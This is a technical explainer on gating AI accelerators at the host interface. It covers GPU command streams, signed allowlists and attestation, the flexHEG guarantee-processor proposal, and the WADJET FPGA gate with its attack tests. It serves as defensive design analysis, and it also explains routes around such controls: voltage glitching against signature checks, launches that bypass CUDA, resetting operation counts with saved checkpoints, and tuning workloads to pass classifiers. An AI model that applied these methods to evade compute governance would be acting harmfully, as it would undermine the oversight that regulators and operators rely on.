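# Admitting only approved kernels, firmware and commands to AI accelerators at the host interface

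## How a host computer gives work to an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large volumes of arithmetic that machine learning requires. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). An accelerator depends on an ordinary computer, the host, to send it programs, data and commands over a link called the host interface. In most servers that link is PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. Engineers call a program that runs on the accelerator a kernel. The same word also refers to the core of an operating system, as in "the Linux kernel".

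An accelerator normally runs whatever kernels its host sends. An admission gate would prevent this by checking code, firmware or commands before they reach the accelerator and blocking anything not on a list of approved items, called the allowlist. Some proposed gates are meant to enforce rules about what AI chips may compute. Many of the working prototypes come from cloud security and are meant to protect a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. What a gate can enforce depends on what the host sends to the chip and in what form.

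### From a PyTorch call to a running kernel

A programmer can multiply two matrices in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, by writing `torch.matmul(A, B)`. This is a case of general matrix multiplication (GEMM), C ← αAB + βC, which dominates AI workloads. In *TaxBreak*, Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) traced the route of such calls on Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs. The call first reaches ATen, PyTorch's internal layer of operations, where a dispatcher reads the matrices' shapes and number formats and selects the software that will do the multiplication.

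That software is often cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of ready-made linear algebra kernels, which uses a heuristic to pick one of its GEMM variants and then packs the arguments. The alternative is a compiler, such as PyTorch's. Its code generator, Inductor, produces kernels for the operations it finds in a model, along with what *Trident* (2026) calls a host wrapper, which is host code that manages memory, prepares the launch arguments and launches the kernel. In both cases, the work goes through CUDA, Nvidia's programming interface for its GPUs, and then to Nvidia's driver.

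The kernel, now machine code, and the matrices must be in the accelerator's own memory before the kernel can run. The accelerator fetches most of this by direct memory access (DMA), which means that it reads the host's memory without the host's processor copying each word. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, found two transfer methods on an Nvidia A40. For copies of 24 KiB or more, the driver issues a command with a source and a destination address, and a dedicated copy engine moves the bytes. For smaller copies, the data travels inside the command stream, immediately after the command that says where to put it. A gate that reads the stream therefore has to parse it properly to avoid mistaking this data for commands.

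To launch the work, the driver first writes its commands into a buffer, which was in host memory on the A40. It then adds an entry with the commands' address and length to a circular list in the GPU's memory. The buffer and list together form the command queue. Finally, the driver signals new work by writing a short number to a GPU register called the doorbell. The number identifies only the queue. The GPU then fetches the new entry, reads the commands from host memory by DMA, and passes them to its compute or copy engines. The last command in the batch makes the GPU write an agreed value to an agreed address once all earlier commands have finished. The host watches for that value before copying the product matrix back.

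A launch command refers to a kernel that is already in the accelerator's memory. It specifies the kernel, its arguments, the number of threads and sometimes an amount of fast scratch memory, according to *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a system for checking GPU programs before they run. For a matrix-multiplication kernel (GEMM), the arguments include the sizes and addresses of the matrices. The same approved kernel can multiply the weights of a small image classifier or of a very large language model, so a gate that checks only the kernel's code cannot distinguish the two.

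Launches are also very frequent. Vellaisamy and colleagues counted about 848 per output token for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and 9,305 for OLMoE-1B/7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. But the same runs used only 77 and 222 distinct kernel names, so an allowlist could be fairly short. The name count is only a rough guide to its length, because the machine code behind a name can differ between library versions and GPU models. Speed is the harder constraint. On the H100, at least 4.7 microseconds pass between a launch call and the start of the kernel, which adds up to about 44 milliseconds per token for OLMoE. A gate that delayed every launch by one more microsecond would add about 9 milliseconds per token if none of the delay overlapped with other work.

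A gate could save time by checking batches, and CUDA already has a way to batch launches. A program can describe a sequence of kernels as a graph, upload it once and then start it with one call. When Yan and colleagues started a chain of 2,000 kernels this way, CUDA 13.0 used 2,216 bytes of commands and one doorbell write, while the older CUDA 11.8 used 45,476 bytes and several writes. The number of doorbell writes is therefore a poor guide to the number of kernels, and a gate would have to examine the graph at upload. This would currently be difficult for anyone outside Nvidia, because many of the commands involved have internal names whose meaning the company has not published.

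### Kernels, firmware and configuration commands

Kernels come from several sources. According to *Kernel-as-a-Service* (2022), device manufacturers and service providers often write the common libraries, such as cuBLAS and its neural-network counterpart cuDNN. These libraries change with each release, and a reviewer could check and approve each release as a unit. AI developers also write their own kernels and can revise them at any time. Compilers such as Triton generate other kernels while the program runs (just-in-time, or JIT, compilation), so no file exists beforehand to approve.

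Firmware is the low-level code that controls a device's hardware, and normally only the manufacturer writes it. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that a device's firmware may rarely or never change during its lifetime, which would keep a gate's list of approved firmware short and stable. This is less true of Nvidia's recent GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how an H100 starts up and finds that Nvidia typically bundles the firmware for the GPU's main control processor with its driver, which passes the firmware to the GPU during initialisation. A new driver release can therefore include new firmware, which would have to be added to the gate's list.

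Configuration commands set how the hardware behaves, such as which operating mode it is in or how it divides its memory among users. The manufacturer's driver issues most of them, during start-up and throughout operation, with values that depend on the machine and the job. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command on the channel between driver and control processor alone. Host administrators can also freely read and change the GPU's control registers directly over PCIe, unless the GPU is in Nvidia's confidential computing mode. Nobody could sign every such command in advance, because the values are unknown until use. A gate would instead need rules, such as a permitted range for each setting, and whoever wrote them would need to know what each register does, which Nvidia has published for only a few registers.

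### Hashes, signatures and reports

A gate usually recognises an approved item by its hash, a fixed-length string that a hash function computes from a file of any length. NIST's definition requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, or two inputs that produce the same output. An allowlist can therefore store the hash in place of the file. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, so a recompiled kernel no longer matches its entry, even if the change is harmless.

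Digital signatures make the list easier to extend. An approval authority, meaning the person or body whose approval the gate accepts, hashes a file and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, so the gate stores one key instead of thousands of hashes, and the authority can approve new files without changing the gate. The signature proves that the key's holder approved those exact bytes, but not that the holder understood what the code does.

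A device with secure boot starts only firmware that has a valid signature from an accepted key. The checks form a chain. On the H100, a small security processor first verifies its own firmware, then verifies Nvidia's signature on the code that starts the main control processor, and that code verifies the next piece. Any such chain begins with a root of trust, which is hardware and code that nothing earlier has checked.

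A signature check alone doesn't keep out old firmware, because a version with a known security hole still has a valid signature. Rollback protection makes a device reject versions below a stored minimum. *Terminology*, part of Arm's documentation on firmware updates, describes signed metadata attached to every firmware image, which includes the image's hash, the device it is for, and anti-rollback information. Kernels would need something similar if an authority wanted to withdraw an approval.

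Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* contrasts secure boot, which blocks bad firmware, with measured boot, which only records what runs: the device hashes each piece of firmware, stores the hash and runs the firmware regardless. Attestation turns such records into a signed report for another party. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes an "attester" that produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" that appraises the evidence, and a "relying party" that decides how to act on the result. The relying party could be a bank's server, which might refuse to deal with a machine in an unknown state. The H100's report has room for 64 measurements, which the verifier compares with reference values from Nvidia. A GPU that fails the comparison can still compute, so attestation restrains its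 owner only if somebody withholds something the owner needs, such as data, a decryption key or a licence.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, so that the operating system and the machine's owner cannot read or alter what is inside. Some TEEs protect a single program, while others protect an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends that protection to the GPU. A TEE is a good place to run a gate's checking software because the host cannot tamper with it there, but a TEE can also hide a forbidden workload from inspection.

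### Where the check sits and whom it must stop

One option is to check in software on the host, which needs no new chips. But most launches bypass the Linux kernel, where an operating system would normally enforce its rules. Nvidia's driver keeps most of its logic inside the application's own process, and that process writes to the doorbell directly. To see the commands, Yan and colleagues altered the open-source part of the driver so that every doorbell write paused the process, which let them read the pending commands before forwarding the write. They built this for performance research and blocked nothing, but a gate could use the same pause to reject commands. They also queued their own commands and rang the doorbell without calling CUDA, so a check inside the CUDA library would have missed them. Anyone who controls the Linux kernel can also remove the pause. To address this, some of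 the designs that Wang and Oswald (2024) survey in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* move the check into a TEE on the host's processor. Honeycomb does this, as does HIX, which takes the main GPU control functions away from the operating system.

A separate device on the link is harder for host software to corrupt. HETEE, a design for whole racks of servers, puts a dedicated security controller between hosts and unmodified GPUs. Because the GPU is unmodified, the device must interpret traffic meant for hardware that someone else designed. On a machine like the A40 server, the doorbell write that crosses the link contains no commands. The commands cross later, in replies to the GPU's reads, and the device has to distinguish those replies from all the other data the GPU is fetching.

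A check built into the accelerator can act on commands after the chip has fetched and decoded them, and the owner cannot unplug it. Graviton modifies the GPU's command processor to do this. The flexHEG proposal would similarly put an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through, on the accelerator's own data path. But only the chip's manufacturer can build these checks in, and hardware changes take years to reach data centres. Graviton's designers had no access to Nvidia's hardware internals, so they could test their design only in emulation.

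Which position is good enough depends on the adversary. Research on GPU TEEs mostly assumes an attacker who controls the host's software, including the operating system, the drivers and even the compiler, and who may listen to the PCIe link. Gu and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, with abilities including replacing the GPU's firmware, moving the GPU between virtual machines, and using the management controller, a small separate computer in the server with its own connection to the GPU. They exclude opening the chip package to probe its wiring. They also exclude denial of service, because a host can always switch the machine off. This second exclusion matters little for an admission gate, since an accelerator that is off can't run unapproved work.

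An owner who wants to evade a rule has the hardware for years and can move an accelerator from a server with the gate to one without it. With a large enough stock, the owner can ruin a few chips while learning how to defeat the rest. A cloud customer wants the protection to work, asks for the attestation report and sends no data if it looks wrong, but when the owner is also the user, nobody on site has a reason to ask for the report. A design that protects a hospital's records from a cloud provider may therefore do little to hold that provider to a limit on its own training runs.

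Assessing a gate requires knowing what it checks, who does the checking, which list it checks against, and what can still get through. For example, a gate in host software might compare each kernel's hash with a signed list. For the matrix multiplication, the host's own processor would check the GEMM's machine code against a list of library kernels signed by the approval authority. Once approved, that GEMM could still run on any matrices, any number of times, and the owner could send anything after disabling the check.

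## The flexHEG proposal: a secure processor that all instructions must pass

An owner can disable an admission gate that runs in host software. The flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) proposal would make this much harder by placing a small secure processor between the accelerator and everything outside it. An enclosure around both would disable the accelerator if anyone forced the enclosure open. *Memo* (August 2024), a document on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, describes the strictest version, in which executable instructions must pass through the secure processor before the accelerator can load them.

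The memo sets two conditions. First, there should be no technically viable way to bypass the check and still use the accelerator, even with sophisticated tools for physical tampering. Second, rule-makers should be able to change the rules without new hardware, so the secure processor has to be a general-purpose computer with updatable firmware. A rule might cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run or require a licence for computations above a certain size.

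In April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues expanded the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a series of reports for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. They call the secure processor a guarantee processor and make blocking optional. An owner could use it just to produce signed claims about past work, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train. The processor would be an admission gate only if it had a ruleset installed, in which case it would refuse work that breaks the rules.

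David "davidad" Dalrymple, a co-author who originated the concept, had envisioned a device that would enforce an internationally agreed ruleset by itself, without reporting to anyone. According to the 2025 report, this is infeasible, at least for early versions, because a chip cannot observe malicious intent and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for an automatic check. Dalrymple's own account of the design, in the talk *flexHEG*, still centers on a processor that blocks any code its policies have not checked and signed off, with new policies arriving perhaps every ten minutes.

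### The guarantee processor and the interlock

Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe the hardware in *Part II*, the technical volume of the series. The guarantee processor would be much smaller and simpler than an accelerator, so its makers could publish the whole design and outsiders could check randomly chosen chips against it. It would need secure boot with rollback protection, a reliable clock for rules that involve time, and enough storage for months of logs. It would accept new rules only if a set number of designated parties had signed them. Petrie and Aarne would also like it to have enough computing power to repeat the work of one of the 192 main processing units in an Nvidia Blackwell GPU.

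The interlock would be the accelerator's only entrance for data and instructions. It would hold this traffic in a buffer that the guarantee processor can read, so the processor could check the traffic and block it if necessary. Petrie and Aarne see an advantage in treating the accelerator as a black box, because designers could then adapt the interlock to new chips without knowing much about their internals. An admission gate would benefit less from this approach because it still has to parse the accelerator's commands, which are partly undocumented.

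The interlock could be a block on the accelerator's own die, a separate small chip beside it, part of its memory, or a relay outside it. The closer it is to the accelerator's arithmetic units, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second with other GPUs over Nvidia's NVLink, and 128 gigabytes per second with the host over PCIe. The host interface is therefore the easiest of the three to inspect, and kernels and launch commands arrive there. But an interlock that covered only PCIe would miss the NVLink traffic. Petrie and Aarne consider traffic between accelerators very important, because each accelerator in a large training run may appear, on its own, to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications.

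The enclosure would protect the connections among these parts. Sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in the walls, would detect an intrusion, and the device could then wipe its keys or permanently alter circuits that the accelerator needs. The enclosure would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available now, at an unknown cost per device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists tamper protection as an open problem, so the memo's condition that nobody can bypass the check is still a goal.

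### Integrating, retrofitting or changing firmware

Chipmakers could build the guarantee processor and interlock into new accelerators. This would give the best security and the best access to data, but it would be slow. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years. They estimate from data on Nvidia's installed computing power that older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. The report, published in April 2025, aims for large-scale deployment by 2027, but even if manufacturers had started that month, chips with the hardware would not have displaced the others until sometime between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

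Retrofitting existing servers would be faster, and Petrie and Aarne favour doing this by replacing or reprogramming the network interface controller (NIC), which connects a server to the data centre's network. Modern NICs already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and data centre operators can sometimes swap in one from another manufacturer.

A NIC is poorly placed to act as an admission gate, however, because kernels and launch commands normally come from the host in the same server and never cross the network. A modified NIC could restrict which servers' accelerators work together and inspect what they exchange, but it could not stop the local host from launching an unapproved kernel. To learn about local work, it would depend on declarations from the host or accelerator and on reading the accelerator's memory by DMA. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner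 might be able to fake those reads. Nvidia's confidential computing mode also blocks third-party devices from reading that memory.

New firmware could turn processors already on the accelerator into a gate. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control cores, some of which run the GPU System Processor, which has access to everything on the chip. Firmware there could, for instance, block operation without a current licence. Nvidia would have to sign the firmware, and outside auditors would struggle to confirm what it does on a proprietary chip. An attacker with physical access might also disturb the supply voltage during the signature check, which can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware.

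Running the checks in a TEE on the host would be quicker still. But it could only help prove what ran, because developers could run other software without the checks, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge.

### Four ways to check a workload

Even with access to every instruction, the guarantee processor needs some method of telling permitted workloads from forbidden ones. Petrie and Aarne describe four.

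**Transparent logging** leaves the judgement to human auditors. The device takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random times and stores their hashes. The developer later hands over the full snapshots, with the code and input data needed to show how each led to the next. The developer has to change little of its software but disclose a great deal. Auditing also takes skilled engineers' time, because a developer could design a workload to look innocent. Auditors might see the logs only after a delay or an incident, which would protect recent trade secrets but further postpone a check that already happens only after the code has run.

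**Automated scanning** is the least demanding option. The device classifies ordinary workloads from measurements such as power use, memory use and communication between accelerators, and perhaps from the kernels' code as well. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running locally could review the logs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, gives the best result for this kind of classifier as 95% accuracy at recognising AI training across ten model architectures. Nobody in that test was trying to fool the classifier. An owner who can test modified workloads against it could keep changing a forbidden one until it passes. A developer whose legitimate job is rejected may have to reveal the job to get it approved.

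**Compute graph declaration** requires developers to describe their work in a form the device can check. A compute graph lists a workload's operations and the data that passes between them. Each entry might name an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and give the dimensions and number format of its inputs and outputs. In a static declaration, the developer submits the whole graph in advance, so a gate could reject the job before it starts. This suits a fixed number of steps through an ordinary neural network, but not a mixture-of-experts model, in which the data determine which sub-networks run. In a dynamic declaration, the host or accelerator declares each operation as it happens, and the device periodically checks the growing record. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most valuable method to develop. They estimate that the description language and checking system would take about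 20 person-years, and that tools to translate kernels into that language would take another four.

**A restricted framework** lets developers use the accelerator only through approved programming interfaces. These might require developers to state a model's size, or might leave out loops whose length depends on the data. Some forbidden workloads would then be impossible to write, which avoids the false alarms of a classifier. Developers would have to give up or rewrite anything the framework doesn't support, including many custom kernels. Adapting PyTorch would reduce that burden, but it isn't designed to withstand a hostile user.

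A restricted framework and static declarations suit an admission gate best because they let it refuse a job before it runs, but they also limit developers the most.

### What a gate could enforce

The table below applies these methods to seven properties that a rule might mention, assuming that the interlock can read code and commands in unencrypted form and that the accelerator executes what it receives. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a matrix.

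| Property | Can a gate check it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code identity | Directly | The gate compares a kernel's hash or signature with its allowlist. |
| Firmware version | Directly | Signed metadata gives the version of any firmware the host sends. For firmware already on the chip, the gate needs secure boot or attestation. |
| Order of operations | Only with a declaration | The gate sees the order in which commands arrive, but needs an approved order to compare it with. |
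| Tensor sizes | Only with a declaration | Launch arguments include sizes, but the gate must know what each argument means to that kernel. |
| Total operations | Directly for one accelerator, only with a declaration for a training run | Counters can give a local total, but incoming data may contain the results of earlier work. |
| Source of data | Only with a declaration | A hash identifies the data, but someone must vouch for where they came from. |
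| Purpose | Not at all | The same computation can serve acceptable and unacceptable ends. |

Code identity is the easiest property to enforce, but it reveals little about the workload, because approved kernels can be combined into a computation that nobody approved. Tensor sizes reveal more. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes about 2MNK operations, so a gate that can read the sizes can estimate the total work. The gate would need an approved description of each kernel's arguments, and a reviewer would have to confirm that the kernel uses them as described.

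Proposed limits on AI training are often limits on total operations. Petrie and Aarne show how interlocks could count these across a cluster. After a power cycle clears an accelerator's memory, its interlock starts with a new identifier and a count of zero. The interlock keeps a table of the highest known count for every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data. Whenever it sends data, it attaches the table, and the receiving interlock keeps the higher count for each identifier. The sum of the counts in the table is the total number of operations that could have contributed to a result.

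Listing each accelerator separately in the table prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 operations, and A would add them to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The table lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A table covering a million accelerators would take up only about 30 megabytes.

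The scheme is vulnerable to data from outside the cluster, because an owner could save a half-trained model, present it as new input and restart the count of operations at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for the hash of each dataset, or that the interlock could accept only data whose hash had appeared months earlier in an auditor's list or a public record. They calculate that with a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ by repeated restarts would take at least 30 months. That would slow evasion considerably, but legitimate developers would also have to wait to use new data or pay for an audit.

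None of these methods can determine a user's purpose, because a gate can enforce a distinction only if it appears in the computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for security flaws in a computer system, where the device cannot detect whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### How large the kernel log would be

A dynamic declaration produces a log of every kernel, and the log's size limits where it can be stored or checked. Petrie and Aarne assume that an accelerator processes 10 kernels per second and that each takes 1 kilobyte (KB) to describe, so one accelerator produces 10 KB of log per second. If 100,000 accelerators run the same workload together, they produce 1 gigabyte (GB) per second. A million would produce 10 GB per second, which is too much for each device to keep a full copy. Petrie and Aarne conclude that the devices would have to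 share the analysis or keep only summaries, such as the table of operation counts.

Ten kernels per second is far too low for at least some current workloads. The table below uses the launch counts per token that Vellaisamy and colleagues measured for two small language models. It assumes that each model generates ten tokens per second, a modest speed for its size, and that each kernel is still 1 KB.

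| Workload | Kernels per second | Log per accelerator | Log for 100,000 accelerators | One accelerator's log after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 10 | 10 KB/s | 1 GB/s | 26 GB |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8,480 | 8.5 MB/s | 848 GB/s | 22 TB |
| OLMoE-1B/7B | 93,050 | 93 MB/s | 9.3 TB/s | 241 TB |

Nobody would run one copy of such a small model on 100,000 accelerators. Large training jobs also use bigger kernels that take longer to finish, so they probably launch far fewer per second than OLMoE does. The log could also be more compact. Because the same kernels recur constantly, the device could store each description once, then record a short reference and the arguments for each launch. At 50 bytes per launch, OLMoE would still produce about 4.7 megabytes (MB) of log per second, more than 400 times the original estimate. Storing months of complete logs on a small guarantee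 processor therefore looks unrealistic for workloads like these, and the proposal depends on good summaries even more than its text suggests.

### Objections and replies

A gate controls what enters the accelerator, but a hostile manufacturer could build a chip that accepts an approved kernel and computes something else. To detect this, Petrie and Aarne propose random recomputation, in which the guarantee processor repeats a small part of the work and compares the results. Checking one entry of a GEMM's result requires only one row of the first matrix, one column of the second and the entry's previous value. If each matrix has 8,192 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 1.1 trillion operations, while recomputing a single entry takes about 16,000. If 1% of the entries were wrong, 500 random checks would find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

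However, the guarantee processor has to read the inputs before the accelerator overwrites them, and the readings have to be genuine. Recomputation also confirms only that the declared operations took place, not that the accelerator did nothing else. To rule out undeclared work, Petrie and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which signed records of all declared work must add up to the data centre's full capacity. Both methods can expose a violation, but neither prevents it from starting.

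Another objection is that a gate cannot classify all code correctly by static analysis, which means examining the code without running it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Petrie and Aarne think it is unclear how much this matters for accelerators, and they point out that a dynamic log avoids the problem because it records the operations that actually happened.

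The theorem is probably a smaller obstacle than it sounds. A gate can refuse any program it can't analyse, so it doesn't have to classify every program, and a job with fixed tensor sizes and a fixed number of steps is fairly easy to analyse. However, the gate would also refuse legitimate code that is too complicated to analyse. Dynamic logging avoids these refusals but delays the decision. This works for a limit on total operations, since the device can halt the job when it reaches the limit. A ban on a particular training method is harder to enforce, because the log may reveal the method only after the accelerator has done some of the forbidden work.

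The most practical criticism is that the proposals lack the detail needed to build them. Ma and Forzani write in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) that proposed enforcement mechanisms "remain largely policy proposals rather than buildable microarchitecture". Ansari notes that the published literature has not addressed how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would reduce performance. This matters a great deal for an admission gate because launches are so frequent.

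Petrie and Aarne provide a roadmap with a budget of $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four projects add up to about 42 to 82 person-years, excluding integration, if the system performs only basic checks. They think deployment could follow in two to four years if integration proves easy. But the roadmap is for the NIC version, so completing it would not produce a gate on the host interface.

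Other designs are more concrete, and they are easier to build than an interlock because they don't examine the workload. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of tiny circuits throughout an accelerator, each of which stops some essential function unless it has recently received a valid licence. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 circuits would occupy roughly 0.5% of an H100. Ma and Forzani would instead slow the accelerator by restricting its fast on-chip memory. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting one such resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. With either design, someone else has to decide when to withhold the licence or slow the chip.

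The memo gives the end of 2025 as the hoped-for date for demonstrating prototypes, with every component at level 7 or above on the nine-level technology readiness scale. In April 2026, Ansari put flexHEG's verification functions at levels 2 to 3, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype, but it measures an accelerator's power consumption from outside and cannot control its instructions. Ansari's rating does not rule out a working interlock later in 2026.

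## WADJET, a hardware gate that releases only whole approved jobs

The flexHEG reports describe an interlock without a working implementation. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) presents a working admission gate, though for a much simpler accelerator that only multiplies matrices. The gate and the accelerator share the FPGA (field-programmable gate array) on a Zynq-7020, a small chip that also has an ordinary Arm processor. An FPGA is a block of logic whose circuits a designer defines by loading a configuration file. The gate sits between the processor and the accelerator. Software on the processor can submit a job, but the accelerator starts only if a separate approval authority has approved that exact job. The design is meant to stop faulty or compromised software from changing an address in a job or resending an old job.

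### From approval to execution

Without the gate, software starts a multiplication by writing to 12 of the accelerator's registers. Each write consists of a four-byte register address and a four-byte value, so a job is 96 bytes. The values give the memory addresses of the input, weights and output, the sizes of the matrices, and some control settings. The last write sets the accelerator's START bit.

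In the prototype, the approval authority runs on a second board, which the first reaches over a network. During setup, the first board registers the addresses of its three data buffers, and the authority then freezes those addresses. The authority composes every job from them and from matrix sizes it holds, so the software submitting the job chooses neither the addresses nor the sizes.

The authority seals each job with Ascon-AEAD128, an encryption algorithm that NIST standardised in 2025. Sealing encrypts the 12 writes and produces a tag, a 128-bit check value that only someone with the secret key can compute. The tag also covers a sequence number, which stays unencrypted. Anyone who alters the job or the number makes the tag invalid. The sealed job then passes through the gate in five steps:

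1. The software copies the sealed job, its sequence number and its tag into the gate, then tells the gate to start. The gate ignores any further changes to them while it works.
2. The gate decrypts the job into a separate buffer, called quarantine, and checks the tag. If the tag is wrong, it discards the job.
3. The gate compares the sequence number with the highest one it has accepted since its last reset, and rejects the job unless the new number is higher.
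4. The gate stores the new number as the highest, which uses up the approval.
5. After confirming that quarantine holds the declared number of writes, the gate sends them to the accelerator one at a time, with START last.

The gate does not interpret these writes. Only the authority has to know what the registers mean. This keeps the gate small and would let it work with any accelerator that takes jobs as a list of register writes.

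### The three conditions

El-Hadedy's guarantee holds only if the gate is the sole path to the accelerator's registers, releases nothing until it has checked the whole job, and accepts each approval only once.

The chip is wired so that only the gate's own bus reaches the accelerator's registers. The registers have no address on the processor's bus, so software cannot write to them even if it controls the operating system. The accelerator still reads and writes its matrices, which are the bulk of the data, directly in memory without passing them through the gate.

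Checking the whole job before releasing any of it matters partly because a cipher such as Ascon outputs decrypted data before it has finished checking the tag. A gate that forwarded each write as it was decrypted could configure the accelerator from a forged job. Giving every write its own tag would stop forgery, but software could still combine writes from different approved jobs.

Suppose the authority has approved two jobs of only four writes each. Job A processes confidential records and stores the result in a private buffer. Job B processes public data and stores the result in a buffer that other programs can read. The authority tags each write separately and numbers the writes from 1 to 8, as shown in brackets.

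| Register | Job A | Job B | Mixed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input address | Confidential records (1) | Public data (5) | Confidential records (1) |
| Output address | Private buffer (2) | Shared buffer (6) | Shared buffer (6) |
| Matrix size | 512 (3) | 512 (7) | 512 (7) |
| Control | START (4) | START (8) | START (8) |

Hostile software delivers write 1, then writes 6, 7 and 8. Their tags are valid and their numbers rise, so a gate that requires only rising numbers accepts all four writes. The accelerator then puts results from the confidential records in the shared buffer, although the authority never approved that combination. A gate that required consecutive numbers would reject write 6 and everything after it, so the job would not start, but write 1 would already be in the accelerator.

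El-Hadedy tested such mixtures in a software model, using 1,000 pairs of approved 12-write jobs and switching from one job to the other at each of the 11 possible points. With a tag on each write, the simulated accelerator ran an unapproved job in 8,000 of the 11,000 attempts, whether or not the numbers had to rise. The other 3,000 were harmless because the remaining writes were the same in every job. The proportion therefore reflects this job format and doesn't estimate how often a real attack would succeed. When the gate checked whole jobs, it released no writes from any mixture. According to El-Hadedy, two earlier protections for cloud FPGAs, ShEF and Salus, check register writes separately, although the tests covered only their published rules, not their implementations.

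Single use prevents replay, in which software resends a job that the authority has already approved. Without it, software could use the approval for one training step to run a million. The authority also sets the matrix sizes, so it can calculate the number of operations in each job. It can therefore put a firm upper limit on the total it has approved, which it could not do with a gate that checks only a kernel's hash.

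The gate uses up the approval before it sends the first write, so software cannot resend a job that fails halfway. Software can withhold a job, or skip one by submitting a later job first, but it cannot run a job twice or run jobs out of order. A reset returns the stored sequence number to zero, which would make old approvals usable again, so every restart must load a new key that invalidates the old tags.

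### Tests and proof

The test workload was a 30-layer version of SmolLM2, a small open language model. Each layer needs seven matrix multiplications, so one pass through the model takes 210 jobs. El-Hadedy ran 100 passes, and the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. El-Hadedy also compared the accelerator's output for 1,980 of them with a software calculation, and every result matched.

The attacks covered all 210 positions in the model. El-Hadedy altered the tag, input address, weight address, output address, sizes or control settings, with 2,100 attempts for each, and resent 2,100 jobs that had already run. The gate released none of the 14,700 jobs. The altered jobs failed the tag check, while the repeated jobs passed it but failed the sequence check. After every rejection, the gate accepted a new approved job without a restart, so an attacker could not disable the accelerator just by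 submitting bad jobs.

These results come from the gate's own status register, because the processor cannot read the accelerator's registers to confirm that nothing arrived. The attacks also did not include some cases, such as shortened jobs and attempts to change a job while the gate is checking it. El-Hadedy covers these cases with a formal proof on the gate's Verilog, the source code that defines its circuits. An automated prover showed that 33 properties hold for all possible inputs, including that the gate never sends a write without a valid tag and a higher sequence number. To check that the properties were strict enough, El-Hadedy planted 12 faults in the code, one at a time, and the proof failed each time.

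The proof assumes that the cipher computes tags correctly, which El-Hadedy checked separately against NIST's test vectors. It also assumes that the gate is reset only once, at the start, so it does not cover an attacker who can reset the gate at will. The proof applies to the source code, not to the finished circuit.

### The cost of ten microseconds per job

With a compiled driver, a sealed job takes about 13 microseconds to start, compared with about 3 for a direct start. Most of the added time goes to copying the sealed job into the gate, which raises the processor's register writes from 12 to 51. The gate takes less than 4 microseconds to check the job and issue the writes.

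At ten extra microseconds per job, the gate adds about 2.1 milliseconds to a pass of 210 jobs. El-Hadedy timed jobs rather than whole passes, and the two types of job had median running times of 0.72 and 2.09 milliseconds. A pass therefore needs between 0.15 and 0.44 seconds of accelerator time, and the gate's delay is about 0.5% to 1.4% of that.

That figure leaves out the time the authority takes to seal a job and send it over the network, which El-Hadedy did not measure and which could easily exceed ten microseconds. The authority could hide this delay by sealing jobs in advance, since the gate requires only that the numbers increase. The figure also leaves out a second sealed packet that follows every job to clear the accelerator's completion signal. This routine write must be sealed too because software has no other way to reach the registers.

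The gate uses about 7% of the chip's lookup tables, the small units that make up an FPGA's logic. ccAI uses more than forty times as many, but it also protects the data, checking and encrypting every packet on its way to an accelerator.

### What remains outside the guarantee

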